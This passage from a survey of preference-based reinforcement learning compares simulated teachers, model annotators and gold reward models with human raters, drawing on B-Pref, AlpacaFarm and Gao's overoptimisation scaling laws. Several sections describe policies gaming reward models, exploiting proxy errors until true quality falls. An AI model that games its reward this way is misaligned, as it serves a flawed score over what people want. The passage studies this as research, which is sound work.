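| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 0.9 |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | A, or no label if the threshold exceeds 5 |
| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | A, or a tie if the threshold exceeds 0.5 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |

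Suppose segment A earns its only reward, 5, on the first of three steps, and segment B earns its only reward, 4.5, on the last. The oracle teacher picks A because its total is higher. The stochastic teacher picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62. The myopic teacher multiplies the first step's reward by 0.9², which lowers A's total to 4.05 and leaves B's at 4.5, so it picks B. With the 50-step segments that B-Pref uses for walking robots, the myopic teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps.

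Both thresholds equal 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a segment's length, so they rise as the policy improves. In the example, the Equal teacher declares a tie once the policy averages more than 5 points per three steps, and the Skip teacher discards the pair only if the policy averages more than 50.

The stochastic teacher has no such adjustment, so its noise depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the task and the best policy unchanged, but it raises the probability of choosing A from 0.62 to 0.99. A method that does well with this teacher on one task and badly on another may simply have received cleaner labels on the first. Lee and colleagues also set the other values by hand rather than fitting them to human labels, and they acknowledge that perhaps no single teacher matches how people behave.

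To score a method, they use a normalised return:

average return of the policy trained on preferences / average return of a policy trained on the true reward

A value of 1 means learning from labels worked as well as learning from the reward. For robot-arm tasks, the success rate replaces the return. Each reported result is the average of the middle half of ten runs, which limits the influence of a few very good or very bad runs.

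### PEBBLE and PrefPPO under six teachers

Lee and colleagues compared PrefPPO with PEBBLE. PrefPPO is Christiano's method rebuilt with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's recent behaviour. PEBBLE reuses old behaviour and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes. It also begins with a period without labels, in which the policy learns to reach many different situations so that the first pairs are varied enough to be worth labelling. The researchers gave PrefPPO the same exploration period and the same way of choosing pairs, so their comparison mostly tests the underlying learning algorithms.

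PEBBLE did better in most environments, with the largest gains on two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. Both methods performed fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, whose labels are never wrong. They often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers, although the Mistake teacher reverses only one label in ten. Lee and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about the Myopic teacher.

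With Quadruped, a four-legged walking robot, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle. Forcing a choice between two nearly equal segments seems to teach the reward model a distinction that hardly matters. Consistent with this, choosing pairs on which the reward model was uncertain gave higher returns on Quadruped than choosing at random, even though the Equal teacher called more of those pairs ties. However, Christiano and colleagues had found that a similar method worsened performance on some tasks, so choosing uncertain pairs does not always help.

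A method can perform well with simulated teachers and still be impractical with people. The B-Pref researchers tuned every algorithm separately for each environment, which requires a score that a developer with only human raters doesn't have. Simulated labels are also free, so studies use many of them. B-Pref allows up to 20,000 on the arm tasks, and Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, set a budget of 80,000 for a hammering task. At four seconds a label, a person would need 89 hours to provide the full budget for one run of that task.

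Most existing work still uses simulated teachers, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *PrefCLM*. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's error types to a setting where a teacher approves or rejects one segment at a time.

### Checking simulated labels against a crowd

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough comparison of simulated teachers with people. The three tasks were standing, walking and running, all with the same simulated two-legged robot. For each task, they collected labels in ten rounds, with 50 people judging every pair, and used the majority's choice as the label. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements. For comparison, they trained matching policies on the oracle's labels.

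Their normalised return has the same name as B-Pref's but is a different quantity. It averages the ratio over the whole of training, or over one phase, where B-Pref takes the ratio at the end. These were the results:

| Phase | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last feedback round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last feedback round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
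| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Whole of training | Human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Synthetic | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

While labels were still coming in, policies trained on synthetic labels and policies trained on human labels performed almost equally well. After the last round of labels, the policies trained on synthetic labels performed better on all three tasks. The gap was largest for standing, where the policy trained on human labels barely improved.

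Human labels had an advantage at the start. In the first round both teachers labelled identical pairs, because the policies had not yet learned anything about their tasks. After 20,000 more training steps, the normalised returns with human and synthetic labels were 0.66 and 0.54 for standing, 0.87 and 0.69 for walking, and 1.01 and 0.96 for running. The 1.01 means that the policy was doing about as well as one trained on the true reward for the same short time, not that the robot could run well, since running takes longer to learn.

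Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties. The crowd labeled many of the first pairs as ties, while the oracle, which declares a tie only when two totals are exactly equal, labeled none. This fits B-Pref's finding that the Equal teacher beat the Oracle on Quadruped. An oracle with an equality threshold might have closed part of the gap, but Metcalf and colleagues tested only the standard oracle.

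Agreement between human and synthetic labels was a poor guide to how similar the resulting policies would be. In the first round, the labels matched on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running, but the difference in return was smallest for running and largest for walking. Agreement among the raters was also a poor guide to which pairs would produce the best policies. The researchers trained policies on three sets of 100 first-round pairs. For walking, the normalised return was 0.56 with the pairs raters agreed on most, 0.87 with random pairs and 0.49 with the pairs they agreed on least. Random pairs also gave the highest return for standing, while high-agreement pairs did slightly better only for running. Pairs that everyone agrees on are often easy, and a reward model may also need harder ones.

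The late gap is harder to explain. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people have trouble telling good behaviours apart once the robot is close to the target. But their raters agreed more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers take this as a sign that labelling became easier. Both claims could be true if the raters increasingly agreed on something that the true reward does not measure.

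The reward used to score the policies also produced the synthetic labels, so the human-trained policy loses points whenever people have a different idea of good standing. The late gap shows that the crowd steered the robot less well towards this particular reward. Finding out whether people would think the resulting behaviour worse would require asking them to compare the finished policies.

The study's setup also favours human labels more than ordinary practice does, because it uses the majority vote of 50 raters for each pair, while most studies have one rater per pair. If each rater independently picks the better segment 60% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The ten runs for each condition drew different subsets of 100 from the same 200 labelled pairs, so the spread between runs does not include the variation that a new group of raters would add.

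Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using synthetic labels to develop methods and to test which parts of a method matter, but they warn that conclusions about algorithms based on synthetic labels may not carry over to people. The warning has better support than the conclusion. Developers need to know whether method X would still beat method Y if people supplied the labels, and the study could not test this because it trained only one learning method. Similar returns before the last round make it more plausible that X would still win, but two methods could respond quite differently to the ties and disagreements that only people produced.

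### When the teacher shares the learner's assumption

PEBBLE and PrefPPO both fit a Bradley–Terry model to summed reward. B-Pref's stochastic teacher draws its labels from the same model, so the learner's assumption about its teacher is guaranteed to hold, though it is at best an approximation for human teachers.

The Mistake teacher violates the assumption that the log odds of a preference equal the gap in total reward. Suppose segments A, B and C have totals of 3, 2 and 1. This teacher prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with probability 0.9 each time, and odds of 9 to 1 require a reward gap of log 9, about 2.2. But if A is 2.2 above B and B is 2.2 above C, A must be 4.4 above C. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) states more generally that the stochastic teacher errs mostly on close comparisons, while the Mistake teacher corrupts easy and hard ones alike and so produces labels that no reward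 function can explain.

A learner can be designed to account for such errors. Christiano's method assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, giving a 5% error rate regardless of how obvious the right answer is. This assumption should help with the Mistake teacher but do little with the stochastic one. A method's robustness score therefore depends partly on whether its designers and the benchmark's designers assumed the same kind of error.

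All six of B-Pref's teachers share a deeper assumption, that a segment is as good as the reward collected in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge segments by regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available decisions. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

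where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation.

Suppose two robots each start four steps from a goal and lose one point per step. One moves two steps towards the goal and the other moves two steps away. Both segments total −2, so a teacher that sums rewards rates them equally. The first robot's regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and the second's is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula with negated regret in place of reward, people will prefer the first segment 98% of the time. In a starker example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a wall but has lost no points yet, while another has escaped a crash with a scrape and lost a few. A teacher that sums rewards prefers the first car.

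Knox and colleagues collected human labels in a simple delivery game on a grid. Regret predicted the labels better than summed reward did, and a learner that assumed the labels reflected regret produced better policies from them. One small game with a known reward is limited evidence about human judgement, but it does show a possible bias in benchmarks. When the labels are generated from summed reward, the results don't reflect the advantage that a method designed for regret gets from its better model of people.

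They also prove that an oracle's labels can leave out essential information, however many there are. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking because it gains half a point on average. If the prize were 9, it would lose half a point on average. In both cases the oracle prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so its labels are identical. The stochastic teacher makes errors, but its error rates depend on the size of the prize, so its labels could in principle distinguish the two cases.

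Replacing summed reward with regret in a simulated teacher takes a lot of computation, because computing the value function V requires solving the task first. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that this was impractical for its realistic tasks. It does not simulate labels from the summed reward of segments, on the grounds that such labels do not match human judgements, and compares complete trajectories instead. The summed-reward and regret models agree on complete trajectories that have the same start and end states, provided that transitions are deterministic.

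Raters can also be influenced to label in line with the preference model that the learner assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed raters the summed reward or the regret of each segment, trained them to judge by one or the other, or changed only the wording of the question. Showing the values and training the raters each brought labels close to the intended model, while changing the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, trained raters who moved to a new task no longer conformed to one of the models, possibly because they were tired. A simulated teacher might therefore match one panel of raters but not another that received different instructions.

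### Recent tests of the teacher's errors

Li, Kethireddy and Das tested directly whether the kind of labeling error changes which method performs best. They started from a perfect oracle and reversed between 10% and 40% of its labels, either at random or according to features of the pair. They compared PEBBLE with three later methods. RIME flags labels as probably wrong when they conflict strongly with its reward model's predictions. SURF uses its reward model to create extra labels, and RUNE uses the reward model's uncertainty to guide exploration.

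These are the average final returns on HalfCheetah, a running task, with 40% of labels reversed:

| Which labels were wrong | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Pairs that the reward model scored almost equally | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Pairs that scored almost equally and looked alike | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

RIME came first when the errors were random and last in the other two cases, where it learned almost nothing. This is probably because its filter flags labels that are unlikely under the reward model. When the model scores two segments about equally, neither label is unlikely, so wrong ones get through. People probably make more mistakes on close pairs, so testing only with random errors has a serious weakness.

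The wider results are less clear than this example. Li and colleagues report that RIME was not the best method in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, but the final returns in their tables give 81%, 50% and 28%. By those returns, RIME came first in about half the settings with each type of error (6 of 12 with random errors and 39 of 84 with errors that depended on the pair). The task mattered more than the type of error. With errors that depended on the pair, RIME won 20 of 28 settings on Quadruped and only 4 of 28 on HalfCheetah. Each return is an average of five runs, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The type of error can reverse a ranking on a particular task, but these data do not show that random errors generally make methods like RIME look better.

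A teacher's error rate can also be a poor guide to how well the policy will perform. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model label pictures from CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The model was wrong 46% of the time, close to chance, yet the policy trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical pictures, where a wrong label does little harm. Two larger models made far fewer mistakes, but policies trained on their labels did worse than policies trained with random errors at the same rate, although the researchers ran each larger model only once.

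Direct comparisons of people and simulated teachers have had mixed results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains on stored labels, reports average scores of 78.6 with a simulated teacher and 75.5 with people. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) found much larger differences. Its planner chooses a robot arm's movements by sampling many possible actions and scoring them with a learned reward. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the planner favour the highest-scoring samples more strongly, and so search harder for a high score.

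The researchers labelled the pairs themselves, without seeing the true reward. In a drawer-opening task, their labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they did not call ties. The reward model trained on these labels was the most accurate on new pairs but the worst to plan with. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs under a gentle search, but failed in all 20 under a hard search, stopping about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With 500 synthetic labels, a hard search failed in 9 of 20 runs. In a plate-sliding task, human labels led to higher returns under a hard search than synthetic labels for the same pairs (1,066 versus 499).

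With 2,000 synthetic labels, searching harder raised the drawer return from 899 to 948. Someone who tuned the planner on those labels would choose the harder search, which never opened the drawer with either 300 or 500 human labels. Some of this difference is due to the number of labels, since 500 synthetic labels were not enough either. But people usually supply hundreds of labels and simulated teachers supply thousands, so a developer who switched between them would normally change the number of labels as well as their source.

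## Simulated annotators and gold reward models for language tasks

A simulated teacher for a robot can derive its labels from a known reward function. Nobody has such a function for a request like "help me improve my handwriting", so researchers who want cheap, repeatable labels need to use a model in place of a human rater. Some use a simulated annotator, a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, and check its choices against people's. Others use a gold reward model, a fixed reward model whose scores they treat as the truth for the length of an experiment. They can then measure another reward model's errors exactly, but only relative to the gold model.

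### AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a training method that wins in simulation also wins with people by running the whole process with both simulated annotators and crowdworkers. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small language model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with sample answers, then had it write two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions. Both groups labelled these pairs, and the researchers trained policies on each set of labels.

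Each of the 13 simulated annotators combines a model with a prompt. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differ in format, in the examples they include and in how many pairs the model labels at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts also tell the model to prefer long or short answers. The software shuffles the order of the two answers because the models tend to favour whichever comes first.

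For training, the program also replaces half of the labels with coin tosses, to imitate people's inconsistency. Half of the tosses match the original label, so this reverses 25% of the labels. Because the coin tosses cost nothing, 1,000 training labels cost $6, compared with $300 from crowdworkers.

The finished systems answer 805 test instructions from five public collections. The same 13 annotators compare each answer with one from Davinci003, this time without reversals, which would not change the ranking. The researchers chose the mix to resemble requests people typed into a public demonstration of a similar model. Simulated win rates on 200 of those real requests correlated closely with win rates on the test set (r² = 0.97).

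For the human version, the researchers hired 16 crowdworkers who had agreed with them on more than 70% of the questions in a qualifying test. They later dropped one whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Both steps probably made the panel agree a little more with the researchers and the simulation than an ordinary crowd would.

These are the win rates against Davinci003, in percent. The systems that learned from preference labels used simulated labels for the first column and human labels for the second.

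| System | Simulation | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n answers) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples (starting point) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 36.6 | 37.9 |
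| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical, is 0.98. Four of the ten systems are models the researchers did not train, and some of these are easy to rank, since almost any judge would put GPT-4 first and the raw LLaMA last. Without those four models, the correlation is 0.94.

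Six systems remain, two of which learned from no preference labels. The other four (PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and further fine-tuning on preferred answers) come in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is encouraging, but four methods are not many. The researchers also left out of the human test two methods that had done badly in simulation, so the test could not show whether the simulation had underrated them.

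The human and simulated rankings disagree in two places. People preferred the model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples to the one fine-tuned on 52,000, by 3.6 points, while simulated annotators preferred the latter by 2.5 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so this disagreement may be noise. The second disagreement is larger, with ChatGPT's win rate 14.6 points above PPO's in simulation but 2.2 points below it with people.

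Dubois and colleagues consider neither mismatch a major mistake. They point out that they told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, and that people and simulated annotators both like long ones. This helps explain why a 7B model could beat ChatGPT when people judged the answers, but not why the simulated result differed. Their finding that simulated annotators favour answers from the model that does the labelling might explain the difference. GPT-4 and ChatGPT both scored about 9 points higher in simulation than with people.

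Even with a good rank correlation, simulated and human results can also differ in ways that matter to a developer. Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers left the starting model's win rate unchanged in simulation but lowered it by 6.4 points with human annotators. Every system the researchers trained lost to Davinci003 in simulation, while people preferred PPO's answers to Davinci003's 55% of the time.

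### Why a more accurate annotator gave worse advice

Without reversals, the 13 simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. Reversing a quarter of the labels lowers the simulated annotators' agreement to about 57.5% (0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35%). A single GPT-4 prompt did at least as well as the 13 annotators, and the best one reached 68%, so anyone choosing an annotator by its agreement with people would have picked that prompt.

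Using labels from a single GPT-4 prompt would have ranked the methods incorrectly. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the policies overoptimised, and the 13 simulated annotators with some labels reversed produced the same pattern. With the single-prompt labels, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1024 scored far above PPO, whereas PPO had won by about 4 points with human labels.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to how consistent the annotators are. They measured how often one label differs from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 0.10 for the single GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the 13 annotators, 0.35 for people, and 0.43 for the 13 annotators with reversals. A reward model can closely learn the rule that a very consistent annotator follows, which leaves the policy few errors to exploit.

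Reversing labels makes the rule harder to learn. Reversing a quarter of them halves the gap in every split, so 60 to 40 becomes 55 to 45. This has somewhat the same effect as using a smaller dataset.

The researchers then used best-of-n to test the two sources of variation separately. Label reversals caused most of the overoptimisation, and 13 annotators without reversals produced none. The researchers tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimisation. Because the simulation was tuned to show overoptimisation, the fact that it does is weak evidence that it works the way people do.

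The consistency figures give another reason for doubt. People's inconsistency rate of 0.35 is about halfway between the 13 simulated annotators' rates with no reversals and with 25% reversals. Matching it would take a reversal rate of perhaps 12%, but even 17.5% was too low to produce overoptimisation in the simulation. Human labels may mislead a reward model in ways that random reversals do not reproduce, for example when most raters miss the same kind of mistake.

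The noisy simulated annotators are also a poor source of training labels for a system that people will use. In human evaluation, PPO had a win rate of 55% when trained on human labels, 50% when trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 43% when trained on the noisy simulated labels, compared with 44% for the starting model. PPO with the noisy labels had gained 10 points over the starting model in simulation, but this gain did not appear in the human evaluation.

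Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend using the noisy annotators to choose a method, then training with that method on human labels. For training a model to deploy directly, they recommend a single consistent annotator. Hyperparameters also need retuning when moving from simulated to human labels. The best KL penalty they found for PPO was 0.002 with simulated labels and 0.02 with human ones.

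Agreement on labels thus does not ensure agreement on which methods are better. An agreement rate counts every pair equally, but training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, and these may be rare among the labelled pairs. Metcalf and colleagues' results with a simulated robot support the same conclusion.

Simulated noise can still be useful for narrower questions, provided researchers check the result with human annotators. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a labelling interface that splits long answers into single claims and links the similar ones. The researchers first tested it on simulated annotators whose error rate they could set, and it helped most when the annotators were unsure. In a study with 160 people, the interface raised agreement with the dataset's recorded preferences by 4.7%, and by 6.4% among people who were unsure, but added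 18 seconds per comparison.

### Gold reward models

Measuring how overoptimisation develops takes many labels at many levels of optimisation, which is expensive with people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human labels, as the gold model.
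2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score.
3. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and tracked its gold score.

The gold model plays the part that the task's true reward plays in B-Pref.

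The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages 0, and scaled them so that one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, no measurement is needed, because the KL divergence follows from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Two simple curves fit the average gold score R:

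best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both values depend on the optimisation method and on the proxy's size and training data. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold near the starting point.

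The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where KL = 4, n = 147 and the gold score is 1. The gold score is 0.90 for best-of-16, 0.95 for best-of-1,000 and 0.66 for best-of-60,000. The curve is flat around its peak, so a developer who picks a somewhat wrong n loses little. AlpacaFarm's human results fit this pattern, with win rates of about 51% for both best-of-16 and best-of-1024.

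For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, at a value of β × d. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, this gives d = 4.06, a KL divergence of 16.4 and a gold score of 1.01. In this example, the two methods reach almost the same best gold score, but reinforcement learning uses four times the KL divergence. A comparison at KL = 16 would give best-of-n a gold score of 0 and make it look useless. Reinforcement learning also uses more KL divergence in real runs, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised.

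The best-of-n curve passed a real test. The researchers chose its form from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. Their other results were:

- Larger proxies reached higher gold scores before the decline.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but using 8,000 different ones did.
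- A larger policy had less to gain from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.
- A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Gao's labels were perfectly consistent and still produced overoptimisation, whereas AlpacaFarm's consistent GPT-4 labels did not. One likely reason is that many of Gao's proxies were much smaller than the gold model, so they could not reproduce it well. Gao's best-of-n search also went up to 60,000 answers, compared with 1,024 in AlpacaFarm. Label noise, a small model or a small dataset can therefore each make a reward model exploitable.

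*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the design to DPO, replacing the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4. The curve Gao used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. DPO and related methods can therefore overoptimise too, although GPT-4's judgements are only a substitute for human ones.

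### Errors that the gold model shares

A gold score measures how far a proxy has drifted from the gold model, but not where the gold model differs from people. Suppose the gold model scores answers with bulleted lists 0.5 points higher than people would, and the proxies learn this from its labels. If training raises the share of answers with lists from 20% to 80%, the gold score goes up by 0.3, which would look like progress in the experiment even though people see no improvement.

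Gao and colleagues name the use of a gold model in place of human raters as the main limitation of their study. With real raters, there is a gap between the reward model and the labels, and another between the labels and what people actually want. A gold model covers only the first. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated, so results might not transfer. All of their models shared the GPT-3 architecture, and a small model can probably imitate a larger one of the same architecture more easily than it can imitate a person. If so, overoptimisation against human labels would set in sooner than their curves suggest.

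Shared errors can also distort a comparison between methods. A method that searches harder will find more of the answers that the gold model overrates and get credit for them. The ranking is reliable only if the methods exploit the gold model's errors to about the same extent, which cannot be checked from the gold scores.

One precaution is to add a second judge. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, studied which pairs are worth labelling. They used a reward model, PairRM, both to label pairs and to evaluate the policies trained on them. They also had GPT-4 compare the answers, and counted a policy as having exploited PairRM if its win rate rose with PairRM and fell with GPT-4. Pairs that the policy's own implicit reward scored almost equally worked better than random pairs, and pairs with a large difference worked worse. A second judge makes such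 a result more credible, but it only catches errors that the two judges do not share, so it would miss a bias toward long answers if both judges had it.

Researchers still use a single model both to label preferences and to evaluate the result. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, simulates raters with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The simulator labels pairs of answers from a much smaller model, Gemma 9B, by drawing a winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. It also calculates the final win rate on 1,000 new prompts.

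The researchers compared ordinary RLHF, in which the starting policy writes all the answers for labelling, with a method that updates the policy after every 64 labels and picks pairs of answers that its reward model is uncertain about. The new method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The figure of a 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, in which 1 million labels with the new method would match 1 billion with ordinary RLHF.

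A tenfold gain is too large to dismiss, but its size with real raters is uncertain. The learner assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the simulator's preferences follow it exactly. The new method also repeatedly collects the simulator's labels on its latest answers, so it can learn the simulator's peculiarities on the kind of answers used in the final evaluation. Ordinary RLHF gets labels only on the starting policy's answers. Repeating the comparison with human raters, or with a judge unrelated to the simulator, could show how much of the advantage remains. Another group could not easily run that test, because the prompts are internal to Google, and Asghari and colleagues say they do not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

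### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of labelled data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as picking the best item from a collection whose rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such items is typically about σ × √(2 log N) above the average, so each further increase in N adds less. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and if a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt, the labels can inform a choice among about 2pM candidates. Aouad and colleagues prove that

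gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few labels, a larger K does not raise the limit and risks overoptimisation, and with a small K, extra labels are wasted. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL, which for best-of-n means ten times as many samples.

They tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so returns diminish steeply for this proxy, but the exact formula remains uncertain. For the larger proxies, the square-root form fit significantly better than log M when labels were noiseless.

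The pattern also held, with a slightly looser fit, when the researchers sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. Noise thus makes each label less useful without obviously changing how the gain grows with the number of labels.

Each prompt in these experiments came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The measured benefit of more labels therefore includes the benefit of more varied prompts, and collecting more labels for the same prompts might help less. The theory also assumes that researchers choose the pairs without any knowledge of their rewards. Asghari's method uses earlier labels to choose pairs, so this limit does not directly apply to it. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection and tests with human preferences to future work.

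### What a fixed budget buys

Researchers use model-generated labels to study methods, but developers also use them to train final products, which raises the question of value for money. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, on general helpfulness and on summarisation. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in a test set.

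They put the price of a human label at $1.30. A synthetic example cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation, including the conversation, two candidate answers and 32 votes from a labelling model. For helpfulness, $100 therefore bought 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic ones.

Synthetic data did at least as well as every human source at every budget where the researchers tried both, from $100 to $1,000. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which win rates levelled off or fell. For Olmo-3-7B on helpfulness, the win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

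Models improved more slowly with human data than with synthetic data, but they kept improving for longer. With 10,000 examples, costing $13,000, the best human source for helpfulness overtook the highest synthetic result for two of the three models. Human data never caught up on summarisation. Qwen-2.5-7B began with a summarisation win rate of 41%, fell to 20% after training on 230 human examples, and needed about 6,000 to recover.

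Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data did not combine the strengths of the two. On summarisation, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52% to 56% with mixtures, compared with 59% with human data and 72% with its best synthetic dataset. The splits gave 95% to 99% of the money to human data, but most of the mixtures still contained more synthetic examples than human ones because synthetic examples are so much cheaper.

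These results are strong evidence about cost for small models, but weaker evidence about whether people or models judge better. In AlpacaFarm, people and models labelled the same pairs of answers. In these results, the answers differ as well as the labels. Tulu 3 8B, an already fine-tuned model, wrote the synthetic answers, and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred ones passes some of Tulu's skill to the model being trained. Part of the advantage of synthetic data may therefore come from better or more suitable answers.

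The evaluation could also favour synthetic data, because the judge was a language model and another language model had labelled the synthetic pairs. Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge against two of the researchers on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with them on 66% to 78%, and they agreed with each other on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summarisation. With only 50 comparisons, each figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way. Such a check measures agreement on labels, which AlpacaFarm found does not reliably predict agreement on which methods are better.

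The price of human labels is less of a problem, since the conclusions hold for any price from $1.00 to $1.60. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers cost about 30 cents a pair in 2023. At that price, the 10,000 human examples would cost $3,000, still well above the few hundred dollars at which synthetic data gives most of its benefit. Lambert, by contrast, reports that human preference data can now cost more than $10 per prompt.

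Human preference data also differs greatly by source. SHP, one of the human sources, infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and models trained on it did worse than the untrained baseline in all three families. Models trained on HelpSteer3, in which annotators followed explicit guidelines to compare assistants' answers, improved steadily with budget. Reddit comments score higher for humour and early visibility as well as for helpfulness, and restricting the topics or filtering by score did not close the gap.

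### How developers use each kind of feedback now

Training on a model's preferences spread after Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022. In that method, people write a list of principles, and a language model chooses the answer that better fits them. Its choices become the preference labels for ordinary RLHF. Unlike AlpacaFarm, Constitutional AI adds no artificial noise, because its purpose is to train a good model, not to predict what would happen with human raters.

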